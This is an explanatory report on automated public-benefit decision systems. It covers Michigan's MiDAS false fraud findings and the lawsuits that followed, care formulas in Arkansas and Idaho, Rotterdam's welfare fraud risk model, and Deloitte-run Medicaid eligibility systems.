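Claimants then had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was usually double the overpayment for sums under $500 and four times the overpayment for anything larger, plus interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff in the suit against the vendors, faced a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If a claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS had the tax authorities intercept their tax refunds, and if that was not enough, the agency took part of their wages. The agency left more than 90% of calls to the number on its letters unanswered, according to a state audit cited by Batchelder.

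### Who did what

The agency wrote the logic trees, and FAST Enterprises, a software company, turned them into code by adapting its existing product, GenTax. In a contract signed in August 2011, FAST agreed to configure almost all of MiDAS, train the staff and develop templates for the letters and questionnaires.

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, began working on the project before FAST did. It helped the state write the request for proposals, then ran the office that kept the project on time and on budget. It also advised the agency on how to catch more fraud.

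SAS Institute, another software company, supplied a fraud-detection program called EDFS. The claimants alleged that the agency used EDFS to make fraud findings, but the court rulings contain far less about it than about MiDAS. By December 2020, SAS was no longer an active defendant, so the main dispute was with FAST and CSG.

### What the error figures measure

The best-known figure about MiDAS comes from a review of 22,427 of its automated fraud findings. According to Batchelder, the review concluded that 93% of them, or about 20,900, involved no fraud. The review covered only cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud, so 93% is the share of flags that were wrong, not a false-positive rate.

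The figure is reliable enough to show that the system failed badly, but its source is somewhat unclear. Batchelder attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, while Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), a union newspaper's report, refers to an initial review by the agency itself. Batchelder also noted that someone had since questioned the figure, but did not say who or why. The figure covers cases that no human had checked, so it does not describe all of the agency's fraud findings.

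In August 2017 the agency announced the results of a wider review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades reported that the agency reversed 85% of the accusations. That would be about 53,000 reversals if the rate applied to all the cases, or about 42,000 if it applied to all the people. Neither matches the 34,000 victims often cited in accounts of the affair, but 34,000 is 85% of 40,000, so the percentage probably describes only the 40,000 or so cases that the software decided alone. Cases in which staff took part would then have a separate reversal rate, and leaving them out gives a lower count of victims.

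The count is also higher for cases than for people, because one person could have several fraud findings. Mendyk had three. A state spreadsheet lists 67,740 entries, which Lawson treated as individuals and Batchelder as fraud decisions.

The agency and the claimants defined automatic fraud findings differently. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings, or roughly 9,300 of 62,784 cases, came from what the claimants called auto-adjudication. The claimants counted any case that passed through the logic trees, so the two sides could classify a case differently if a clerk opened the file and MiDAS did everything else. The most commonly cited figure, about 40,000, is close to the agency's own early estimate of the number of people affected.

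Someone whose fraud finding was reversed may still have been overpaid. The examiners overturned every finding that rested only on a missing reply, because a missing reply is not evidence of intent. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake, so by her account she owed back some benefits but no fraud penalty.

### Who noticed, and how late

People inside the system objected early. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice. Some administrative judges hearing appeals complained that the agency was privately sending them its reasons for the fraud findings. According to Batchelder, the agency then removed those judges from fraud cases.

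In April 2015, 18 months after the launch, a group of claimants filed a federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. That summer the Auditor General criticised the agency's handling of returned mail. In August the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered staff to switch off the automatic fraud findings. She testified that employees had told her the system was finding fraud too often.

In September, a Department of Labor official warned her that an automated system could not legally make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. In November, the department reported that Michigan's practices violated federal law in six ways. The state legislature then passed a law, signed in January 2017, that barred the agency from making fraud determinations without human verification.

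By then, MiDAS had been making fraud findings for 22 months, and the agency took another two years to review them. The agency may have delayed partly for financial reasons. Its account for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $160 million in December 2016, according to the Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017). Nobody has established how much of this the agency took wrongly, and some of it surely came from real fraud. But an agency whose funds grow with each fraud finding has little reason to look for false ones. The day Governor Rick Snyder signed the human-verification law, he also signed one that took $10 million from the account to help balance the state budget.

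### Money from the state

The *Zynda* plaintiffs, including the car workers' union, asked for changes in the agency's practices rather than damages. Under the settlement of February 2017, the state stopped collecting on the disputed findings, agreed to review them and promised to report on its progress for two years. The Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017) quoted a lawyer for the plaintiffs who expected findings against more than 35,000 people to be reversed.

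Refunds came slowly at first. By December 2016 the agency had returned about $5.4 million to 2,571 people, and said it lacked current addresses for some others. The total announced in August 2017 was $20.8 million, which covered wrongly collected penalties and interest but not resulting costs such as late fees and court charges. State House Democrats said families had lost homes and gone bankrupt, and complained that the agency had not explained how it reached the total.

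*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action filed in state court in September 2015, sought compensation for the seizures. For several years it seemed open to anyone whose money the state had taken since September 9, 2012. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that, under the state's Court of Claims Act, the class could include only people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, six months before the suit began. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that date, so the ruling excluded the people it had affected earliest, who had generally waited longest for their money.

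The plaintiffs won a second ruling in July 2022, when the same court held that they could seek money from the state for violating its constitution. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October.

A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), a report by the Lansing news service MIRS, describes how the money was divided. Interest had raised the fund to nearly $21 million. The lawyers received about $6.6 million, and $13.2 million remained for claimants after administrative costs. The lawyers had identified 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. The average share was about $4,100, though 969 people who had suffered hardships such as eviction or bankruptcy received more.

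The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything their clients had lost "or better", and each class member did receive more than the state had seized. But the class included only about 8% of the 40,000 people usually counted as victims. The others had no share in this settlement, however badly the accusation had damaged their lives, though some got refunds from the agency.

### When a contractor counts as the state

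*Cahoo*, a federal lawsuit filed in March 2017, named both agency officials and the vendors as defendants. By the later rulings, only one due process claim remained. It relied on Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute that allows suits against those who violate constitutional rights while using state power. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, not companies, so the claimants had to show that the vendors were "state actors".

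In a 2018 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described two ways a private company can qualify as a state actor. One is to perform a function that belongs to government, but the Sixth Circuit reads this narrowly and has accepted little beyond running elections, taking land by eminent domain and operating a company-owned town. The other is entanglement, in which the state compels or encourages the company's conduct, or the two act together. Holding a government contract is not enough, even for a company that does no other work.

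Lawson found that the contracts entangled the vendors with the state enough for the case to continue. CSG's project office worked alongside state employees and had to mentor them under its contract. SAS had to test its software with the state's help, fix the defects and work under the direction of state managers. FAST did not contest the point at that stage. FAST and CSG argued in 2021 that they were not state actors, but Lawson rejected the argument.

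Vendors normally work closely with officials on large software projects. This may well improve the product, but it makes it easier for citizens to sue them. Private companies also do not get qualified immunity, so a vendor can remain a defendant after the officials it worked for have been dismissed from the case.

### The vendors' defence

FAST and CSG put all the responsibility on the agency, which they said had written the rules and directed that MiDAS use them. The companies said they had not decided any claims, supervised anyone who did or collected any money. They called auto-adjudication a "myth", because the software contained no artificial intelligence and, in their account, human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. They also argued that if the agency had failed to check that its system was lawful, that was an independent decision that broke the causal link between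 their work and the harm. FAST added that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith at a time when no law prohibited automated decisions.

Much of this is true. Clayton Tierney, who led the project for the agency, testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG could not set policy, and following some of its advice would have prevented harm. CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed and that the questionnaire explain the accusation, but the agency did neither.

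CSG's other advice was much worse. It recommended spreading wages across a quarter when better information was missing. It also urged the agency to "[r]everse the current Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh. It suggested removing answers from the old questionnaire that led to findings of no fraud. The request for proposals it helped write required a system able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", which is hard to reconcile with CSG's own recommendation that examiners review each decision.

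The most awkward evidence for FAST was its own promises. It had agreed to develop letter and questionnaire templates that met state and federal delivery requirements, and Tierney testified that the whole product was meant to comply with the law. Michigan law at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and Lawson thought a computer program was clearly not a representative. Agency witnesses disagreed about who had written the forms. One testified that no vendor employee had helped with the wording, while two others said FAST employees were on the team that drafted it.

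Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to end the case in his March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. He ruled that a company can share responsibility for a harm even when an official takes the final step, if that step was foreseeable. He also held that the good-faith defence protects those who relied on a law that a court later overturned, whereas the software vendor FAST had relied on its customer. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that the "just following orders" defence had been out of favour since the Second World War.

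Lawson decided only that a jury could reasonably side with the claimants, not that FAST or CSG was liable. He considered FAST's argument about causation stronger than CSG's because FAST may have had very little control over policy. Had the case gone to trial, the agency would probably have taken most of the blame for the logic trees, but FAST would have had more trouble defending the letters.

### How the case shrank to four people

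The claimants' bargaining power depended on bringing a class action for everyone MiDAS had accused. In December 2020, Lawson refused to allow one. Some people had received confusing notices and others none at all, and the amount of human involvement varied from case to case, so no single answer could decide everyone's claim.

Lawson did think that a class might suit people whom the agency had accused solely because they did not reply. But the plaintiffs available to lead it, Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole, had all filed for bankruptcy without listing this lawsuit among their assets. A legal claim that arose before a bankruptcy belongs to the estate that repays creditors, so the vendors could argue that the three had no right to sue. Lawson feared that this argument would take over the case, which made them unsuitable to represent the others. Cahoo's lawyer had suggested bankruptcy after hearing about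 her debt to the agency.

Another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, then asked to join and lead a new attempt. Lawson turned her down because she had known about her claim before the suit began four years earlier, and the Sixth Circuit agreed.

The officials' immunity took longer to resolve. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) held that, if the allegations were true, the officials had violated a clearly established right to a hearing before losing property. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that none had been drawing benefits at the time of the fraud finding. They lost money months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. The Sixth Circuit ruled two to one that no earlier case had clearly prohibited this, and granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey. Lawson had already dismissed the claims against three other officials because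 he saw no evidence that they had shaped the policies or forms.

The majority conceded that the programme was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". In Batchelder's view, the injury happened when the agency issued the fraud finding, and appeal rights were little use to people who did not know they needed them. The evidence on whether Cahoo knew is mixed. Someone had checked her online account 22 times in the year between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted to deleting the agency's emails. But the emails did not mention fraud, and she was no longer claiming benefits.

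### The $180,000 settlement

The ruling left the claims against FAST and CSG pending, but it must have weakened them, because three appeals judges had just closely reviewed the same four plaintiffs' cases and two had stressed how much notice the plaintiffs received before losing any money. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in return for $180,000, or an average of $45,000 each before any legal fees, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said the companies would clearly have won at trial.

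FAST went further and said that the plaintiffs had conceded, after extensive discovery, that it was not responsible for any of the alleged harm. The earlier record does not support this. Discovery had closed before the rulings of December 2020 and March 2021, and in 2021 the plaintiffs were still arguing that FAST was responsible because it had developed the forms and built the system. In 2020 they had made a much narrower concession about a different company, that CSG may not have had final authority over the agency's policies. If they later cleared FAST, they most likely did so as part of the settlement. Such a statement would be a term the parties agreed to, and no court has made the same finding.

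### What each side paid

| | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds to claimants | $20.8 million | The agency |
| *Bauserman* settlement | $20 million | The state legislature |
| *Cahoo* settlement | $180,000 | The vendors |

The public paid about $227 for every dollar the vendors paid. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference because it includes refunds of money the state should never have taken. The ratio between the two settlements alone is about 111 to 1. Michigan had also paid about $47 million for MiDAS.

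None of the three lawsuits required FAST or CSG to reimburse the state. FAST had promised to comply with the law, so Michigan might have had a claim under the contract, but FAST's obvious defense would have been that the agency supplied the rules. The claimants could not enforce that promise themselves, and their constitutional claim reached FAST and CSG only after years of argument about whether the Constitution applied to the companies.

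### The replacement

The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings but was still using MiDAS during the pandemic, when *Judge* (Detroit Free Press, 2021) quoted Anthony Paris, a lawyer for the *Cahoo* plaintiffs, predicting that the same problems would return. In 2023 Michigan signed a ten-year contract with Deloitte, already a major supplier of state benefit systems, to build a successor for about $78 million. According to Carr, the agency planned to have it working by 2025.

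The contract's source code escrow clause would help Michigan if Deloitte failed or the state wanted to change suppliers. It does not replace an accuracy test, because complete, working code can still contain a rule that treats an unanswered letter as fraud.

The 2017 law on human verification applies no matter which company supplies the software, but how well it protects people depends on what the human reviewer is required to do. Agency examiners who followed the MiDAS logic trees also had to find fraud when a claimant did not answer a questionnaire. To learn whether the new system is safer, Michigan would need to test both the rules and the staff who apply them on old cases with known correct outcomes.

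## Arkansas, Idaho and Rotterdam: who is allowed to see the formula

Testing an automated decision system on old cases requires the formula and a record of the right answers. People outside the agency rarely get either, and sometimes the agency doesn't have them itself. Arkansas cut disabled people's home care with a formula that its own officials struggled to explain. Idaho cut disabled people's care budgets with a formula it refused to disclose. The Dutch city of Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and later gave the model to journalists, who examined how it worked.

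### Arkansas: the same hours for everyone in a category

Arkansas Medicaid pays attendants to help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. For about 17 years nurses set each person's weekly hours, commonly up to 56, according to the legal research service Midpage. In January 2016 the state switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). An assessor recorded answers about each person's health and abilities, software used fixed rules to assign the person to a category, and everyone in that category got the same number of hours. Nurses could no longer adjust the result.

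*Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, recounts that almost half the people in the programme lost hours. The people who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, which would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32. Some went without food, lay in soiled clothing or faced a greater risk of falling.

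The research network interRAI developed the method, which University of Michigan professor Brant Fries helped design, and a vendor turned it into software for Arkansas. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which draws on a workshop with the lawyers involved, found that the method itself did not identify cerebral palsy or diabetes and that the software also contained several coding errors. The Markup (2020) blames the vendor, which it says inadvertently failed to account for the two conditions and so reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The difference affects who pays, because a vendor that coded the method faithfully could blame the state's choice of method, much as FAST blamed Michigan's rules.

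Nobody found these faults until people working on the lawsuit examined the code. In the opinion piece *Automating Medical Mayhem*, Feldstein (2018), a doctor, wrote that even the officials who had introduced the system could not easily explain the cuts. Fries agreed that most people could not follow the formula, but did not think this mattered. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the website of his university's health policy institute (University of Michigan IHPI). He also said he recommends phasing in such systems and letting staff adjust the results, and that Arkansas had ignored his advice.

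The washing machine is a poor comparison because its owner can see whether the clothes are clean, and can return the machine. A woman with cerebral palsy whose care hours had fallen could see that she had too little care, but not whether the cause was a strict rule, a wrong answer on her form or a coding error. She needed to know which it was to get it fixed.

The courts dealt mostly with what the state had told people. In November 2016 a federal judge ordered Arkansas to explain each cut in plain terms and with reference to the method. In May 2018 a state judge named Griffen barred the state from using RUGs to set anyone's hours, because the public notice of the new rules had not described the change in method. Officials got an emergency rule from legislators the same week. Griffen called this "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the agency in contempt, according to the Arkansas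 Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state's highest court overturned the contempt finding in 2019. The officials did have a problem, because the federal Medicaid agency had told them it would not approve a return to nurses' discretion, the newspaper also reported.

In January 2019 the state replaced RUGs with another assessment. Nurses employed by Optum, a health services company, asked the questions, and an algorithm sorted people into tiers. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers, reports that the new system found 30% of people ineligible for any care.

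Ginger Elder lost all her care under the new system, and two other plaintiffs lost part of theirs. All three asked the state to continue their care during their appeals, as Medicaid rules require, but they went without services for two to three months. The state called this a mistake and restored the care after they sued or their lawyer intervened. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, the Eighth Circuit ruled on the allegations before any trial. It held that recipients had a clearly established right to adequate notice, so the officials could not claim qualified immunity at that stage. The named defendants were all state officials and did not include Optum.

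The method is still used elsewhere. Dow (2026), a writer with cerebral palsy, reports that nearly 900 Nebraskans faced similar cuts in September 2026, citing NBC News coverage of the interRAI algorithm.

### Idaho: a trade secret in a spreadsheet

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. Around 2011 some budgets fell by as much as 42%. A lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, asked the state how it had calculated them, and the state's lawyers replied that the system was a "trade secret". He sued, and within weeks a federal judge ordered the state to disclose it. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), he told a US Senate committee that the secret was a set of formulas in hidden cells of a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet. A state employee had written them, so there was no vendor's product to protect.

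The formulas came from a statistical model. The employee used software to predict each person's spending from past spending and the answers to a needs assessment. The spreadsheet started everyone at a fixed sum, then added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman whose budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the budget to $30,167.94 before the other adjustments.

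The data behind those amounts were poor. The department began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, about 30% had ID numbers that matched nobody in its systems, and many others were incomplete or absurd, including one budget of $24 million. The model used only 733 records, a loss of 79%. The court put the loss at 66% of the original sample, but that figure fits the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard.

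Idaho argued that the remaining 733 records were a large enough sample. A model can work with that many if they resemble the people it will be used on, but these didn't. The department's own analyst found that one populous region was substantially underrepresented because of a change in its record-keeping.

The department estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, or about 360 to 540 people, but it had never checked the actual number. When staff had previously reviewed budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them, but the state had since abolished that review. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly until lawyers advised it to stop during the lawsuit. In March 2016 the court ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process.

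Eppink's team also asked the officials running the programme who could explain why the revised formulas had cut some budgets so severely. Each witness named a different colleague, until the answers went round in a circle.

Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, a private company, was responsible for a second secret. Part of each budget depended on scores from its standard assessment, and the state would not let participants use the scored booklet at appeal hearings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected this too. Its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (June 2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the formulas, the underlying data and the assessors' manuals.

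Idaho agreed to build a new tool, but again chose one whose manual participants couldn't see. The assessment, owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities and used by 20 states, was selected after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three products. Nobody seems to have asked whether participants could see the manual. When the lawyers requested it in 2021, the state was willing to share it, but the publisher refused, and the state defended the refusal in court to keep the contract. Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that the judge told Idaho to disclose the manual on request in budget appeals or find another vendor. The publisher withdrew, and Idaho had to start again.

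In March 2025, almost three years after the deadline for the new tool, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the department in contempt. The judge blamed the department for delaying the launch without asking the court for more time. He did not blame it for choosing an assessment with a secret manual, a problem he thought nobody had foreseen. That September the state was still holding public sessions on how to choose a tool.

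Taxpayers have borne much of the legal cost. The court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $400,000 in 2016 and another $115,380 later, and in 2025 it ordered the state to pay for a year of monitoring by those lawyers. The state and its officials were the only defendants, although a publisher's secrecy had caused some of the delay.

### Rotterdam: a model anyone could test

Rotterdam began using its model in 2017 to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The consulting firm Accenture built it for the city, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). The city retrained it each year and held the code, the data and the finished model, so it could release them itself.

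In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how Rotterdam's model worked and how they tested it for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and WIRED magazine. The model combined 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It used 315 facts about a person, including age, languages, relationships and caseworkers' comments on appearance, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. An investigation could mean a request for bank statements or a home visit in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

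The journalists sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam gave them a working model. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. It had accidentally left real individual records, without names or postcodes, in the charts' source code, where the journalists found them.

They then ran two kinds of test. The first compared how often the model put different groups in the riskiest tenth. The second changed one fact at a time. For example, they scored two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone was male in one and female in the other, so any gap between the scores came from gender alone. They repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

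Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the riskiest tenth, and people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely as fluent speakers. Parents were overrepresented by a factor of 1.7, but having one child, all else equal, raised the figure only to 1.09, so most of that gap came from other traits that parents tend to share. When the journalists combined several traits, they found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

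Age was the most important factor in the model, but the training data had the least information on young people. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. About 21% of the recipients the city had investigated at random had broken some rule. If the improvement applies to that rate, about 32% of the people flagged had broken a rule and 68% had not. For every 1,000 investigations, the model would have found roughly 105 more cases than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called its performance "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but 105 extra cases is a small benefit for scoring 30,000 people on their private lives.

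The journalists could show that the model treated people differently because of gender and language, but not whether it was wrong about some groups more often than others. To check that, they needed to know who in the data had actually committed fraud, and the city withheld this on privacy grounds. The missing data might have helped the city's case, because some groups may really break the rules more often, and a model that reflected this would also flag them more often.

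Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned that its data could produce biased results and that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city accepted the journalists' finding of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests.

### Who wrote it and who withheld it

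| | Who wrote it | Who withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care categories | interRAI researchers, with software by a vendor | The state left them out of its public notice |
| Idaho budget formulas | A state employee | The state |
| Idaho's first assessment booklet | Houghton Mifflin Harcourt | The state, supported by the publisher |
| Idaho's second assessment manual | The disability association | The association, supported by the state |
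| Rotterdam fraud model | Accenture, for the city | The city, until it released the model in 2022 |

A contract that gave the government ownership of the formula or the right to audit it would have helped in only some of these cases. Idaho owned its spreadsheet and still hid it. An agency that can inspect a system may not want to let the people it affects do the same.

### How a mistake survives

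An Idaho assessor scores how well someone can do dozens of tasks, such as preparing a meal, over 13 pages of the booklet, then copies the scores onto worksheets by hand, adds them up and enters the totals in the software. A few points can change the budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions but not copy them, and hearing officers would not make the state produce the booklet, so participants had no way to prove that a score was wrong.

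A participant with the booklet could prove that a score was wrong, but would need the formula to show that correcting it would raise the budget. Even with the score corrected, the formula might allow too little money for a particular need. Proving that took the original data and three experts, who cost Eppink's team more than $40,000. The Arkansas faults were even harder to find, because the software would give a person with cerebral palsy too few hours even if the assessor recorded every answer correctly.

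The hearing did little to correct this because Idaho's hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back, but could not change a budget. Eppink recalled them saying they lacked the authority and expertise to question the tool's result.

To measure the tool's errors, the agency must compare what the tool gave people with evidence of what they needed, and that evidence can't come from the tool itself. Idaho pointed out that participants on average spent less than their budgets. But participants had to plan their care within those budgets, so the budgets would look adequate even if they were far too small.

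Staff raised 62% of the reviewed budgets, which shows that many complaints were justified, but appeals are also a poor measure because they leave out people with low budgets who never complained. In March 2015, 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure such people could appeal, a manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

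A better method is to have skilled staff reassess a random sample without seeing the tool's answer. Rotterdam's random investigations did this, and without them nobody could estimate how many of its flags were wrong. Arkansas could have compared the new hours with years of nurses' decisions. Those decisions were an imperfect standard, because officials believed that nurses had played favourites, but a sudden drop for people with cerebral palsy would have been easy to see. Instead, officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours, and recipients said that the state could not produce data on changes in either direction.

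### The arguments for secrecy

Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which sells tests, told the Idaho court that copying would cost it a great deal of money. The concern is fair, and copyright does not fully address it, because a test can lose its value once the people taking it have studied it. The judge released only the pages needed for an appeal, under an order restricting their use. That seems to protect most of the publisher's income, since a competitor or a future test-taker would learn little from one person's scoring pages.

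The association that owned the second assessment did not accept such a compromise, although it sold the manual on its website for $130. Idaho could have bought a copy for each of its 3,600 participants for $468,000, less than the legal fees the court had already awarded. The association may have worried more that other states using its product would face the same demand. If a court forbids a state to use a secret test, the publisher can withdraw the test and keep it secret, and the state pays for the replacement. Idaho could have asked about disclosure before choosing the product, at no cost.

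The investment argument does not apply at all to Idaho's own spreadsheet, which the state had no plans to sell.

The second argument for secrecy is that people will game a formula they can see. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt called this "teaching to the test". The concern is plausible, since families who knew which answers brought the most money might exaggerate. But families already heard the questions at the interview, and assessors also checked medical records. The Idaho rulings describe hundreds of people with inadequate budgets and no case of gaming.

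Gaming is a more serious worry in fraud detection, because some of the people being checked are trying to hide something. But the most important input to Rotterdam's model was age, which nobody can change, and the model was only modestly better than random selection, so publishing it risked little. A city with a much more accurate model would have a stronger case for keeping the details of the current version private while giving independent testers full access.

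Rotterdam's best reason for secrecy was privacy, because the training data included people's mental health histories and debts. But independent testers could examine such records on the city's own computers without taking copies. Rotterdam declined to share details of the replacement model it was developing, so the people scored by that model would again depend on the city to check it for bias. The city had code to test whether certain groups were overrepresented among the tenth of people the old model rated riskiest, but never ran it.

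## Deloitte's benefit eligibility systems in 25 US states

The US states that hire the consulting firm Deloitte own the software that decides who gets Medicaid, but they depend on Deloitte to change it, whereas Rotterdam held its own code and could retrain its model every year. A state that finds a fault may wait months or years for the repair, and often pays for it. Meanwhile, eligible people can go without health coverage or food aid.

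The KFF Health News investigation *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (2024) found that 25 states had awarded Deloitte contracts worth at least $6 billion in total for benefit eligibility systems. About 53 million Medicaid enrollees lived in those states in April 2023.

### What the software does

An eligibility system receives an application, checks details such as income against other records, applies the programme's rules and sends the applicant a notice of the decision. It repeats the check at each renewal. Some states use one system for Medicaid, cash aid and food aid through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), so a single fault can affect all three. These systems follow fixed rules. State officials and Deloitte staff work together to turn policy choices into code, according to *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems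 Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024).

Medicaid's rules are hard to code because a person can qualify in many ways, for example as a child, a new mother or a disabled worker, and each has its own income test. The software needs to check every one of these routes before it refuses anyone. Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis, applied in August 2025 under a programme for disabled people who work. The state refused her, saying she wasn't disabled and earned too much. Her lawyer believes that the system failed to register her disability and so counted all her earnings instead of half. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines until the state approved her in January 2026, as NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reported in July 2026.

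Deloitte told the reporters that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people. Michigan's health department said it knew of no widespread problem.

### Why states keep choosing one company

The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing a state's Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running it. If a state negotiates $1 million off the price of new software, the state saves $100,000 and federal taxpayers save $900,000. State officials therefore have little to gain from negotiating a lower price, although they do all the negotiating.

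Federal approval rules also favour the company that already has the contract. A state must submit a detailed plan before work starts and get permission to change its approach. Those reviews averaged 43 days in 2024, according to *Don't let work requirements become the next expensive government tech meltdown* (Menchaca and Mansell, 2025), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. For a state with a deadline, extending the old contract is often quicker than holding a tender. If the state does hold one, it may give extra weight to bidders' experience in other states. Deloitte's bid in Michigan cited its work on similar systems in 31 other states, a count that must include more than the 25 eligibility contracts.

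An experienced vendor can have a poor record, and buyers have trouble checking. Arkansas officials considering Deloitte asked about its problems elsewhere, particularly in Rhode Island. Deloitte replied in 2017 that it did not believe it had needed a corrective action plan on any eligibility project in the previous five years, according to part of the KFF investigation republished by ArcaMax. Arkansas gave the company a $345 million contract. A state caseworker who later used the system said it "had a lot of bugs".

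States also lack people who can judge their vendors' work. Matt Salo, a former head of the National Association of Medicaid Directors, told KFF Health News that the vendors were "running circles around the state capacity". In 2010, Michigan's auditors found that Deloitte had not passed on the knowledge the state needed to run its system, called Bridges, and that state agencies had managed the project poorly. The original contract of about $70 million grew by $50 million. Michigan's contracts with Deloitte for Bridges since 2006, including that one, add up to roughly $768 million, and the latest runs until 2030. The state's unemployment agency separately hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS. The state now says it could run Bridges on its own. If so, it has stayed with Deloitte by choice, perhaps because moving would cost more than it would save.

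Some of Deloitte's dominance comes from other companies' failures. Tennessee hired it in 2016 after cancelling a contract with Northrop Grumman over chronic delays.

### Shared code, separate bills

Deloitte built Tennessee's system partly from components of Georgia's. Wisconsin's system, which dates from 1994, began as a transfer from Florida. Reusing working code is sensible, but it should make each new system cheaper. *Understanding government procurement, with Luke Farrell*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems that interviews a former White House technology adviser, discusses why states pay full price 29 times for the same faulty code.

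Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's national human services division, rejects the premise. He told KFF Health News that the systems are custom and that a change one state requests probably has no bearing on another state's software. States do set different income limits and connect their systems to different local databases. But much of Medicaid law is federal, so misreading a federal rule can produce the same fault in many states at once.

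In 2023 federal officials found that 30 states had been checking households' eligibility improperly, so that children could lose coverage because of a parent's income or a missing form. Nearly 500,000 people were due to get their coverage back. Farrell, who worked on the problem, puts the number of children affected at more than 500,000. Deloitte is not solely to blame, because several of those states presumably used other vendors and the states themselves had misread the law. Still, a company that runs 25 of these systems is better placed than any single state to notice a shared mistake, although its contracts pay it to fix such mistakes one state at a time.

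### From fault to repair

States set aside a fixed number of programming hours each year, so repairs compete with new features and with updates required by changes in the law. Work beyond those hours requires a contract amendment and more money.

Two advocacy groups sued Florida in August 2023, alleging that its notices didn't explain why people were losing Medicaid. About a month later, the state asked Deloitte what it would cost to change the notices. Deloitte estimated that the work would take 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 hours that Florida buys in a year. It later proposed a narrower change that would take 12,000 hours, or 95% of the annual allowance. The Deloitte manager in charge acknowledged in court that extra hours mean more revenue for the company.

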